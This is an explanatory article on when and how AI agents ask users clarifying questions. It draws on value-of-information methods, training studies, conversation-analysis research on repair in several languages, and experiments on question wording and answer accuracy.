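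Suri and colleagues penalize the agent each time it asks about the same field again, but the first question about any field carries no penalty. They tested the agent with simulated users on tasks such as booking travel and editing documents. When requests were ambiguous and the agent used GPT-4o, it made 59.7% of the required tool calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task, compared with 55.7% and 2.56 questions for the best alternative. However, it still asked an average of 1.08 questions when the request already contained everything it needed. The other methods asked about twice as many, but a user would have good reason to find even one unnecessary question annoying.

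*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full formula. In its method, REVOIR, a language model generates several things the user might want and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies and scores the action the agent would take after each one. The score can reflect how bad a mistake is, so in principle the wrong currency counts for more than the wrong paper size. In one experiment, messages carried no penalty up to a word limit and a growing penalty beyond it.

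On simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask about such preferences satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods designed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In another version of this test, which used a smaller model, users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then relied more on corrections, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for all the other methods.

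These calculations cover only possibilities the agent has thought of. If it has never considered that the company might use fiscal quarters, it will give the calendar quarter a probability of 1 and find that asking has no value. Rules that need no probabilities, such as minimax regret, have the same limitation because they also start from a list of possibilities.

### Why training can discourage questions

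Many agents don't explicitly calculate whether a question is worth asking, and how often they ask depends largely on how developers trained the model. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in conversations involving teaching, emotional support and persuasion. They gave GPT-3.5 the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the next message in place of the teacher, supporter or persuader. Then they counted clarification questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I understand". On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for the model. People giving emotional support asked for it in 3.1% of theirs, and the model never did.

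Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training is part of the cause. In this training, someone marks the better of two replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce replies like the preferred ones. The figures for separate kinds of message are more mixed. After preference training, a version of the open model Mistral asked follow-up questions in 16% of its messages, down from 20%, but it more often acknowledged what the other person had said. It asked for clarification in less than 1% of messages both before and after training.

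This training would plausibly work against questions because the people comparing replies never see the next reply, where the benefit of a question comes. Suppose ten people have asked for the quarterly report and are comparing a finished report on the calendar quarter with a question about which quarter they mean. If the agent's probabilities are right, seven of them see exactly the report they wanted next to a message that makes them wait. Most will choose the report, although guessing loses 12 minutes on average and asking loses 2.

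Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore have a simulated user answer the question and the model reply again. The preference then depends on how well that second reply serves the user. In the report example, all ten people would get the right report, and the three who meant the fiscal quarter would clearly prefer the conversation that began with a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi found that models trained this way gave better answers than models trained on single replies, and that the method could also teach models when to ask.

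Simply encouraging a model to ask is less effective. When Shaikh and colleagues added a prompt to do this, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages, compared with 28% for people. It also asked for clarification slightly more often, but its requests were no more likely than chance to come where people had asked for it.

### Asking compared with carrying on

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the agent might have done just as well without it. CLEAT, the training method that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore compares runs that start from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. The agent asks about a particular detail in some runs and carries on as it normally would in others. Huang and colleagues call the difference in average results the residual query value.

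An agent that carries on can still ask its own questions, so the comparison measures what this particular question adds to the agent's usual behaviour. The result also depends on how well the agent uses the reply. The same question has value for an agent that acts on the answer but none for an agent that ignores it. The standard formula would give the question the same value for both agents, because it assumes the best possible decision after every reply.

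The value of a question can also change as the agent improves. One task was to write a program that averages data from a table, without being told which column to use. Before training, the agent always used the first column. Afterwards, it wrote a program that let the user choose the column by name, so it had less need to ask. In another task, training made a simulated user's answer more useful. The user said they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent copied this phrase into a flight search, which failed, while the trained agent understood it and found a suitable itinerary.

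At each point where the agent could ask a question, a fixed component lists up to six details it could ask about. A small neural network, called the controller, predicts the value of asking about each. The agent usually tries two of them, one favoured by the controller and another chosen with less regard to its predictions, to expose the controller's mistakes. Of the five runs, two have no added question, two add the favoured question and one adds the other. The results then train both the controller and the agent. Because the controller influenced which questions were tried, the researchers reweight the results so that those questions don't count too heavily. After training, the agent asks about the detail with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

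Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it in ten settings from four benchmarks. Another language model played the users. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings, six of which appear here:

| Setting | Untrained model (%) | Best other method (%) | CLEAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel around a user's preferences | 26.7 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Judging whether an instruction needs clarification | 65.7 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
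| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Answering questions with missing information | 38.7 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Answering questions with false premises | 57.2 | 60.2 | 61.3 |

The first two improvements are large. The last four are only about one or two percentage points. The researchers ran each method just three times, and the results often varied by more than that between runs. The evidence that CLEAT beats every alternative is therefore much stronger for travel planning than for customer service.

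The experiments also support distinguishing a question's information from its value. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward an agent for questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. When Huang and colleagues trained the same small model with that reward, its score rose from 26.7% to 43.8% on travel planning but fell from 20.9% to 18.0% on retail customer service. They also tried using a measure of information to choose which questions CLEAT should explore during training. Performance fell in all six settings they checked. In airline customer service it fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% reached with no such guidance. This may be because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

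Another test, on the IN3 benchmark, separates how often an agent asks from how well it judges when to ask. Some IN3 instructions lack important details and others are complete. One measure is how often the agent asks when details are missing. A second, judgement accuracy, also counts whether it goes ahead when the instruction is complete. If 70 out of 100 instructions lacked details, an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but only 70% on the second. CLEAT asked in 85.6% of the cases that needed it and had a judgement accuracy of 84.0%. Some other methods asked about equally often but differed considerably in accuracy.

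Even a well-timed question may miss the problem. One task asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order and wrongly states that English orders them by length. Agents trained with two other methods asked for clarification but didn't challenge the false rule, then applied it and answered wrongly. The agent trained with CLEAT asked about the rule. On IN3, it recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On the questions with missing information, it settled every necessary point in only 35% of tasks but answered 48% correctly.

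CLEAT covers the benefit of asking much more thoroughly than the cost. Huang and colleagues subtract a cost only where a benchmark specifies one and otherwise set it to zero, though a limit on turns may still discourage unnecessary questions. An agent trained with zero cost could learn to ask about the quarter even when it was 99% sure, although asking would take 2 minutes and save an expected 24 seconds of rework. The method also requires repeating the same conversation several times with the same user goal, which is practical with a simulated user but hardly with a real one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also relied on simulated users, and their word limits are only a rough substitute for the time and attention a question takes from someone in the middle of other work.

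## Open requests, restricted requests and offered interpretations

A question's form partly determines how much of the user's time and attention it takes. An agent unsure about "quarterly" could ask "What do you mean?", "Which quarter?" or "The calendar quarter, July to September?" All three could lead to the same report, but "What do you mean?" leaves the user to work out what the agent didn't understand, while the last question may need only a "yes".

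Dingemanse and Enfield (2015), in *Other-initiated repair across languages*, classify clarifying questions by how precisely they locate the trouble and the kind of reply they invite. An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without locating it. A restricted request, such as "Who?", is used to ask for more about one part of the earlier turn. A restricted offer, such as "You mean John?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or reject. There is no open offer, because anyone who proposes an interpretation has already narrowed the problem.

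Dingemanse and Enfield also classify questions that list alternatives as restricted requests. The question tools built into agents typically show the user a few options to choose from, so they mostly produce questions of this kind.

Restricted forms can also deal with things the speaker left out. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015) draws on a collection of 227 repairs from British and American conversation. In one, a man says that some of the things "they've done" are pretty rotten, and another asks, "in France?" The question continues the first man's sentence with a detail he hadn't mentioned. Other people in the recordings replace a vague phrase with a more exact one, or insert a word. An agent asked to send the quarterly report to the Paris team can likewise replace "quarterly" ("for July to September?"), add something to the end ("in French?") or insert a word ("the Paris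 sales team?").

### Repair in twelve languages

Most of the early research on repair used English recordings, so it was unclear whether speakers of other languages had the same choices. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. For each language, a researcher filmed friends and relatives talking, often while they ate, cooked or played games, and transcribed about four hours of conversation.

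The team searched 48.5 hours of conversation for all other-initiated repairs and found 2,053, about one every 1.4 minutes. They counted a question only if the original speaker treated it as a request for repair, by repeating, explaining or confirming something. This excluded remarks such as "Really?" when they only expressed surprise.

All 12 languages had the same three types, which on average made up 92% of the repairs in each language. The rest combined these types in more complex ways.

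| Type | Example | Average length (characters) | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | Repeating the earlier turn |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 | Repeating or clarifying one part of it |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | "Yeah" |

More specific questions received shorter replies, relative to the length of the turn that caused the trouble. This pattern did not differ significantly between languages.

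Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people use the most specific form they can, and call this the specificity principle. They found no language in which listeners save effort by saying "Huh?" every time and leaving the rest of the repair to the speaker, though they point out that such a language is possible in principle.

Dingemanse and colleagues also measured how much a repair delays the conversation. A repair takes two turns, a question and a reply. Together these were about 1.7 times as long as a randomly chosen turn, but about the same length as the turn they fixed, which was if anything slightly longer (1.2 to 1). The researchers call this similarity in length the conservation principle. Repairs stay this short because people don't repeat what the other person has already understood. The listener who asked "Who?" about Sibbie's sister had evidently heard about the baby, so the speaker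 only had to repeat the name.

This ratio was much the same for all three types, so a more specific question did not make the repair shorter overall. It did shift work from the speaker to the asker. After "Huh?" the speaker has to repeat everything, while after "She had a boy?" the speaker only has to confirm, because the asker has already said nearly all of it. People who choose the most specific form they can therefore take on work to spare the other person, which Dingemanse and colleagues describe as a form of altruism.

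The researchers measured effort by counting characters, which closely tracks how long a turn takes to say but not how much thought it takes. This probably makes specific questions look easier to ask than they are. To ask "She had a boy?", a listener has to reconstruct what the speaker probably said, which a character count doesn't measure.

### When people say "Huh?"

Nobody can observe the most specific question a listener could have asked. The evidence for the specificity principle is therefore indirect, and comes from the circumstances in which people use open requests. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated how likely a repair was to begin with an open request, rather than a restricted form, under different conditions:

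| Condition | Probability of an open request |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular interfered | 39% |
| There was noise during the earlier turn | 78% |
| Somebody else was talking at the same time | 76% |
| The listener was busy with something else | 76% |
| The earlier turn was relatively long | 31% |
| Other talk came between the earlier turn and the repair | 16% |
| The earlier turn answered a question | 9% |

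People mostly said "Huh?" when they had probably missed what the other person said and couldn't be more specific. Answers rarely led to such open requests, perhaps because a person who has just asked a question knows roughly what to expect. *Speaking through a noisy channel*, by Schlangen and Fernández, reports an experiment that supports the role of noise. Pairs of people worked together over a voice link while noise replaced about 10% of one person's speech. Their partners made more clarification requests of a form that earlier research had linked to hearing problems.

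Even when nothing obvious interfered, people used an open request in 39% of repairs, which fits the principle less well. Some may have misheard for reasons the researchers couldn't detect, but others may have chosen the easy option.

For an agent, the most relevant figure is the 16%. "Huh?" doesn't specify what it refers to, so people assume it is about whatever somebody has just said. Once the conversation has moved on, that assumption is wrong. Kendrick found the same pattern in English. Open requests came directly after the turn with the trouble 90.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for single question words such as "Who?" Questions that name the thing they are about, such as "Who's Phillips?", usually came later, with only two of the nine in the collection directly following that turn.

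An agent that comes back to the user after reading forty files should therefore at least repeat the words it is asking about, as in "Which quarter should the quarterly report for Paris cover?" The researchers suggest that a delay also gives listeners more time to make sense of what they heard. An agent that has spent an hour on the task has had plenty of time, so it should be able to ask a specific question.

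Most of the conditions that favour open requests don't apply to agents. A typed request usually arrives complete, without noise or overlapping speech, and the agent can reread it. A message that breaks off halfway or a badly garbled dictation might justify an open request, but an ambiguous word doesn't. The user is more likely than the agent to be distracted, and may reply "What?" if the question arrives while they are doing something else.

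### Forms people use in conversation and in tasks

Before the comparison of 12 languages, computational linguists had classified clarification requests in more detail because they wanted dialogue systems to understand and produce them. Purver and colleagues, whose four readings of "Paris?" came up earlier, also sorted the requests in their British recordings by form. They used a stretch of 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts, which included school lessons and business meetings as well as everyday talk. The examples below apply their categories to the request about the report.

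| Form | Example | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional phrase | "Pardon?" | 30.7% |
| Reprise fragment (repeats a phrase) | "The quarterly report?" | 29.1% |
| Non-reprise (puts the problem into words) | "What do you mean?" | 13.6% |
| Reprise sluice (a short question built on a question word) | "Who?" | 12.8% |
| Literal reprise sentence (repeats everything) | "Send the quarterly report to the Paris team?" | 5.3% |
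| Gap filler (completes an unfinished sentence) | User: "Send the, er…" Agent: "Quarterly report?" | 3.8% |
| Wh-substituted reprise (swaps in a question word) | "Send the what to the Paris team?" | 3.6% |
| Gap (repeats the words before the problem) | "Send the quarterly…?" | 0.5% |

Conventional phrases such as "Pardon?" are open requests, and about four out of five concerned which words the speaker had used, not what the words meant. An agent that writes "Pardon?" can therefore expect the user to repeat the request, which won't help if the agent has already read every word correctly.

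Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004), in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, found some of these categories too broad. If someone says they are going to Paris, both "Paris?" and "The capital of France?" count as reprise fragments, although the second rephrases the word instead of repeating it. Rodríguez and Schlangen therefore recorded several features of each request separately, such as whether it was a complete sentence, how it related to the earlier words and whether the asker's voice rose or fell at the end. They also recorded what kind of problem caused the request, what sort of reply it received and whether the asker seemed satisfied.

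They applied this scheme to the model plane recordings, a set of 22 German dialogues with 230 clarification requests in 3,962 turns. More than three quarters of the requests were fragments. Over half of the requests rephrased the earlier words, and about a quarter repeated them. A request's form was often a good guide to the problem behind it. Repetitions were more common than expected when the asker hadn't heard properly, and rephrasings when the asker wasn't sure which object the speaker meant. Intonation separated these problems even more clearly. The asker's voice rose in 23 of the 24 requests about hearing, but fell in 88 of the 104 about which object or place the speaker meant.

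An agent's typed question has no intonation, so its wording has to make clearer what the agent is asking. "Quarterly?" would be as ambiguous as "Paris?", but "July to September?" can hardly be anything except a question about which months to include.

Even a single question word can show the user what kind of problem the agent has. In Kendrick's recordings, people asked "which" when they could think of more than one possibility, and "what" when they couldn't identify any. One woman pointed and asked her friend whether he could see "the wall". He could see more than one, so he asked, "Which wall." Likewise, an agent that asks "Which quarterly report?" suggests that it has found several, while "What quarterly report?" suggests that it has found none.

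People also offer interpretations more often when they are working on a task. *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (Rieser and Moore, 2005) applied a slightly extended version of the German scheme to 31 telephone calls in which customers booked trips with an experienced travel agent, and compared the results with those of the two earlier studies. Requests to confirm something made up 46.6% of the 418 requests in the British conversations, 61.7% of those among the model builders, and 73.5% of the 98 in the travel calls. Requests to repeat or explain something made up 39.5%, 14.8% and 19.8%, respectively. For example, when a customer said they would return on Thursday the fifth, the travel agent asked "The fifth of February?" rather than asking which month.

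Restricted offers are even more dominant in a more recent set of Dutch recordings. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) uses dialogues in which 19 pairs of people took turns describing unfamiliar geometric objects for their partner to identify on a screen. Annotators found 252 restricted offers, 31 restricted requests and only 10 open requests. Partners in such a task know what the possible answers look like, so they can nearly always suggest one. An agent that has read the company's earlier reports also has a good idea of the possible answers, so it can usually suggest one too.

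Rieser and Moore recommend that dialogue systems follow the travel agent and present a hypothesis for the user to confirm. Their results show what people do, but are only indirect evidence that it works. Requests went unanswered 6.1% of the time in the travel calls and 17.0% in the British conversations, but the British recordings often had more than two speakers and poor sound, which Rieser and Moore think may explain part of the difference. In the German dialogues, 15.7% of requests left the asker unsatisfied and trying again, but Rodríguez and Schlangen do not report which forms failed most often. None of these studies experimentally compared different forms of the same question.

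### Who is responsible for the problem

The choice of form also has a social side, which is easiest to see in Vietnamese. Vietnamese speakers usually refer to themselves and each other with kinship terms, such as "elder sister" or "younger sibling", even when they aren't related, so almost every remark shows who is senior to whom. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* (Sidnell and Vũ, 2024) uses this to compare how senior and junior speakers initiate repair, based on 96 repairs from five recordings of people of similar age talking in cafés and restaurants in Hanoi.

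Eighteen of the repairs began with an interjection such as "ha?", the equivalent of "huh?" Thirteen of these came from a senior speaker to a junior one, two from a junior speaker to a senior one, and three from people who treated each other as equals. Repetition, usually with a question particle added, was more common among junior speakers, who initiated 21 of the 30 repairs of this kind.

In one recording, a junior woman checks with a senior man that a karaoke room cost 80,000 dong an hour. He says "Ha?", and she repeats the whole question. In another, a junior woman asks her companions where they go swimming, and they say Định Công. "Định Công, eh?" she asks, and one of them says yes.

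Sidnell and Vũ argue that these forms assign responsibility for the trouble. "Ha?" doesn't suggest that the listener is at fault, and leaves the speaker to find and fix the problem. Someone who repeats the words shows exactly what they heard, so the speaker only has to confirm it. Vietnamese speakers consider it rude to say "ha?" to a senior person. One of the two exceptions came from a waitress whose customer unexpectedly asked whether the wings on her T-shirt meant she could fly. She replied "Dạ?", which also expresses respect.

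These results qualify the specificity principle without contradicting it. Dingemanse and colleagues studied informal talk between friends and relatives and did not report whether status affected the choice of form. The Vietnamese recordings suggest that how much work an asker takes on can depend on whom they are asking. Sidnell and Vũ mention similar findings from Samoa in the 1980s, where high-ranking people left more of the clarifying to others. But the numbers are small, and the rule against saying "ha?" to a senior person may be stronger in Vietnamese than in many other languages.

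Agents are supposed to save their users work, so their position is roughly that of a junior colleague. An agent that says "Your request is unclear, please clarify" makes the user responsible for both the problem and its solution. If it instead says "The reports folder uses both calendar and fiscal quarters. Which should I use?", it attributes the problem to the folder, which is arguably the real source, and the user only has to choose between two options.

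Junior speakers' repetitions are a less useful model for an agent. Sidnell and Vũ found that the asker often had no apparent difficulty hearing or understanding, and seemed to repeat the words to show attention or support. An agent can imitate this by asking, "You'd like me to send the quarterly report to the Paris team?" The question is polite and easy to answer, but it repeats the ambiguous word "quarterly", so a "yes" gives the agent no new information. A restricted offer helps only if it replaces that word with something more definite.

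### The quarterly report in three forms

Suppose the user means the calendar quarter. The agent could ask about it in any of the three forms, and the user could settle the matter with the following replies:

| Form | Agent's question | Reply that settles it | Words from agent and user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "What do you mean?" | "Send the report for the calendar quarter, July to September, to the Paris team." | 4 and 14 |
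| Restricted request | "Which quarter do you mean?" | "The calendar one, July to September." | 5 and 6 |
| Restricted offer | "Do you mean the calendar quarter, July to September?" | "Yes." | 9 and 1 |

The open request is harder to answer than the word counts alone indicate. Before writing those 14 words, the user has to guess that "quarterly" caused the problem, because nothing in "What do you mean?" points to it. They might instead explain who is in the Paris team or resend the same eight words.

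Speakers sometimes guess correctly which word caused the trouble. In a Siwu conversation that Dingemanse and Enfield describe, a mother asks her son to get her "the thingy", and he says, "What?" She tells him to bring the small pot. "Thingy" was obviously vague, but "quarterly" seems clear to someone who has only one kind of quarter in mind.

More specific questions require more work from the agent. It has to notice that the company uses two calendars before it can ask "Which quarter do you mean?" It also has to judge which one the user is more likely to mean before it can offer the calendar quarter. When people talk, this work takes the asker about as much effort as it saves the other person. An agent uses some computing time to save the user's attention, so it has even more reason than a person to do as much of the work as possible. But the user still has to read the question, and a long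 explanation can take up as much attention as the agent's work saved.

An offer is also less efficient when there are many possibilities. With a 0.7 probability that the user means the calendar quarter, seven users in ten can answer "yes", and the agent can infer from a "no" that the others mean the fiscal quarter. If the agent had found five versions of the report that it considered equally likely, four users in five would have to say "no" and then explain which one they wanted. A restricted request or a short list of options would work better in that case. An offer may also lead some users to agree with an interpretation they would not have chosen themselves.

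### Precise questions about the wrong problem

A specific question saves the user work only if the agent has found the right problem. In one of Kendrick's recordings, James asks his housemates when they will be ready. Kerry asks "Ready for what?", and he answers, "To do the boost." She asks what boost, he says "Out the room", and she tells him she needs about five minutes. Ben then asks, "What room", and James tells him it is this room. That fully answers a precise question, but it doesn't help, because Ben doesn't know what "boost" means. When Ben asks about that, James playfully repeats, "Do the boost." James explains that he means "Leave" only after Ben says, "I don't understand."

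Ben's last remark was his least specific, and it was the one that worked. This exchange shows that a precise question can get a true and direct answer and still miss the problem. James was teasing, so the example doesn't show that vague questions generally do better.

An agent can make the same mistake without anyone teasing it. Suppose the user thinks the finance department has already written the quarterly report and only wants the agent to send it. The agent doesn't find the report, assumes it has to write one, and asks whether the user means the calendar quarter. The user correctly says yes. The agent then writes a second report, with slightly different figures, and sends it to Paris. It would have exposed the mistake by saying, "I can't find a quarterly report to send. Should I write one?" A vaguer question, such as "Which report do you mean?", might have exposed it too.

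Someone who has missed most of a sentence usually knows it and has to ask "Huh?" A language model, however, can produce a plausible, precise question about almost any request, whether or not it has understood the main point. People's questions are limited by what they have understood, so an agent that always asked the most specific question it could write would not be following the specificity principle as people do. Before asking which quarter the user means, the agent should have some reason to think that the quarter is the only thing it doesn't know.

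## Wording a question the user can answer

An agent that has found the right problem can still get a poor answer, because people's replies depend partly on how a question is worded. For example, a user who isn't sure may say yes to "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" because the wording makes it easy to agree.

### Answers built into questions

In 1988 the conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz described how people often seek information by "offering a candidate answer". Someone whose colleague missed a meeting can ask "Why weren't you there?" or "Were you ill?" The second question contains a possible answer, so the colleague can tell how much explanation the asker wants. A restricted offer from an agent has the same advantage. A user who reads "Do you mean July to September?" can see that the agent needs only a range of months.

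A candidate answer also shows what the asker expects. People usually ask yes/no questions about things they consider at least somewhat likely, as Bolden, Heritage and Sorjonen (2023) explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on such questions. People do say "no" when they mean it, but it tends to come late and with a reason, while "yes" tends to come promptly and without explanation. In one Russian conversation, Rita asks Ella whether she is working anywhere. Ella pauses for 0.8 seconds, then says she isn't yet and is having a rest. A comparison of ten languages found that negative answers came 0.1 to 0.5 seconds later than positive ones in all of them, although later research on questions with little at stake found a smaller difference.

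The grammar of a question can also show how certain the asker is. In an example from Bolden and colleagues, a doctor asks a woman who has recently given birth and has unexplained back pain, "Did you have any problems with your baby?" When she says no, the doctor asks, "The delivery was alright, was it?" and finally, "Didn't have any operations". With each question the doctor sounds surer that nothing went wrong. An agent can likewise ask "Does Paris use calendar quarters?" or write "Paris uses calendar quarters, right?" A user with only a vague memory may take the second version to mean that the agent has checked, and so find it harder to contradict.

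Negative questions can also cause misunderstandings in writing. If an agent asks "You don't want the September returns included?" and the user replies "Yes", the meaning depends on the user's language. In Japanese, a positive particle agrees with a negative question, so the reply would mean "Right, leave them out." Danish, French and German have a separate word for contradicting a negative question, but English doesn't. An agent can avoid the problem by asking "Should I include the September returns or leave them out?"

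The sociologist Geoffrey Raymond argued in 2003 that the form of a yes/no question also sets up an expected form for the reply. English speakers usually answer with some version of "yes" or "no", and when they don't, they often have some difficulty with the question. Bolden and colleagues describe a patient who is asked about drug allergies and says "Not that I know of, no", putting the reservation before the answer. Suppose an agent asks "Do you mean the calendar quarter?" and the user types "Paris budgets by the month". The user has neither agreed nor disagreed, which suggests that the question makes a wrong assumption. An agent that takes the reply as a "yes" because it mentions months will miss this, and an interface with only "yes" and "no" buttons would have kept the user from saying it.

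### "Something else" and "anything else"

The best-known experiment on this kind of wording took place in doctors' offices, where many patients have more than one concern but mention only one at first. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007), Heritage, Robinson and colleagues tested whether changing one word in a follow-up question would bring out the rest. They recruited 20 family doctors, half in Los Angeles County and half in a medium-sized Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Each patient listed their concerns on a survey before the visit. The researchers filmed the visit and counted a listed concern as unmet if the doctor and patient didn't address it.

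Each doctor first saw four patients in the usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask once the patient had presented their main concern. One group asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other group replaced "anything" with "something". The words differ in what linguists call polarity. People say "I don't have any pain" and "I have some pain", but not "I have any pain", so "any" slightly suggests that the asker expects a "no".

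*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the study, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to the "something" question and 53% to the "anything" question. In the usual visits, 37% of such patients left with an unmet concern. The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with those visits. The "anything" question made no statistically clear difference, though it may still have had an effect. Neither question made visits longer or led patients to raise more unlisted concerns, so "something" doesn't seem to have made people invent problems.

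A later British trial found no such effect. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, randomly assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "any other concerns", ask about "some other concerns" or work as usual. Patients discussed about as many concerns in all three groups. The trial was designed to test whether a larger one would be practical, and there was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires reported leaving without raising everything they had planned to. In about half of the visits without a scripted question, patients brought up further concerns unprompted. The British wording, "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", is also less natural English than the American version.

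Leydon and colleagues suggest that when doctors ask may matter more than whether they say "any" or "some". *Agenda-Setting Revisited*, another study of primary care, found that questions such as "Any other concerns?" were comparatively good at getting patients to add something, especially early in the visit, despite the word "any". The evidence for "something" therefore comes mainly from one experiment with 20 doctors. An agent that asks "What else does Paris need in the report?" avoids the choice, but none of these studies tested that wording.

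The American experiment also shows that tilting a question towards "yes" is useful when the person then has to give details. A patient who says there is something else has to name it, which a patient who said "yes" only to be polite couldn't do. But a user who says "yes" when asked whether they mean the calendar quarter has nothing to add, so the agent can't tell whether they thought about the question.

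### When none of the answers fits

A candidate answer or a list of options saves effort only if it includes the right answer. Suppose an agent asks, "Should I convert the figures at the September average or the year-end rate?" Both options assume that Paris wants euros. If Paris wants dollars, the user has to notice the assumption and object to it, which is harder than picking a rate. The open question "Which currency does Paris need?" takes longer to answer but doesn't assume a currency.

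Similarly, an agent that offers July to September and August to October assumes that the user wants the latest quarter. Most question tools let the user type an answer, which helps users who see that neither option fits. Others may choose the closer option, especially if they think the agent knows more about the company's calendar than they do.

Passive agreement can mislead the agent. Suppose that 70 users in 100 mean the calendar quarter and 30 the fiscal quarter, as before, and that one user in five says "yes" to whatever the agent offers. If it offers the calendar quarter, 76 users say "yes", and six of them mean the fiscal quarter. If it offers the fiscal quarter, 44 say "yes", and 14 of them mean the calendar quarter. If the agent has to offer one interpretation, it should offer the more likely one, but even then about 8% of the agreements are wrong. It can reduce the risk by including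 something the user can check, such as the months or last year's total, since "calendar quarter" may mean little to someone outside finance.

### How people answer ready-made questions

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) measured how often people answer simple questions correctly. Each participant chose a familiar Amazon product category and read the description of a randomly chosen product. The description then disappeared, and a search system asked a series of questions, such as whether a certain feature was relevant to the product. Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure", and after each answer they saw pictures of the 16 products the system considered most likely.

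In one version, with 53 participants, the system ignored mistakes and used the correct answer. In the other, with 48 participants, it used whatever people said.

| | System used the correct answers | System used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 78.3% |
| "Not Sure" | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
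| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

In the first version, 98% of participants said the questions were easy to answer, but they got about one in six wrong. Wrong answers took about as long as correct ones (7.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.6), so speed would be a poor way to detect them. "Not Sure" answers took 10.8 seconds. Almost all the answers to some questions were wrong, and Zou and colleagues think those questions may have been ambiguous. When the system used people's own answers, their mistakes made it need nearly twice as many questions.

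These error rates would greatly reduce the value of a question. In the earlier example, asking which quarter to use was worth a net 10 minutes if the user was certain to know. It would be worth only 2 to 4 minutes if users answered as accurately as these participants. The comparison is rough, because the participants were paid to look for a product they hadn't chosen. People probably remember their own requests better, though they may not yet have decided some of the details. The study also supports including a "not sure" option. Without one, about one answer in ten would have been a guess that the agent treated as information.

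Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how option-based questions affect people's attention to what follows. They asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions, each with two options, and gave a benefit and a drawback for every option. In one task, participants had to choose a smart lock and arrange for installation within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. Its recommendation followed their preference, but in two of each participant's three tasks it broke a stated requirement, such as the one-week deadline.

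Participants who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the task that a question had covered. For example, someone who had chosen professional installation and then saw a professional installer in the recommendation was apparently less likely to notice the late date. Zheng and colleagues tested the questions together with the personalised recommendations they led to, so either may have caused the effect.

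The experiments show that people find ready-made answers easy to use and often like the results. Neither experiment compared a list of options with an open question, so they don't show whether people answer more accurately by choosing an option than by using their own words.

### What a software user can be expected to know

Good wording can't help if the user doesn't have the information the agent asks for. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem with agents that fix programs based on users' reports. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (problem reports) from open-source projects, each with tests that determine whether a fix works.

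The paper starts with 112 issues from the wider SWE-Bench collection that experts had judged badly underspecified, and sorts the missing details into six categories. Implementation details were missing from 37% of these issues, external references from 15%, steps to reproduce the problem from 12% and version information from 3%. The other two categories were error information and expected behaviour, and the paper is inconsistent about which was missing from 65% of the issues and which from 33%.

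To find out which details mattered most, the researchers had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each of the 500 issues, each leaving out different categories of detail. They ran a coding agent on 700 of these versions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues. They then trained statistical models to predict success from the categories that remained, and used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among its contributors, to estimate how much each category added to the predictions.

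| Category | Example of a missing detail | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% |
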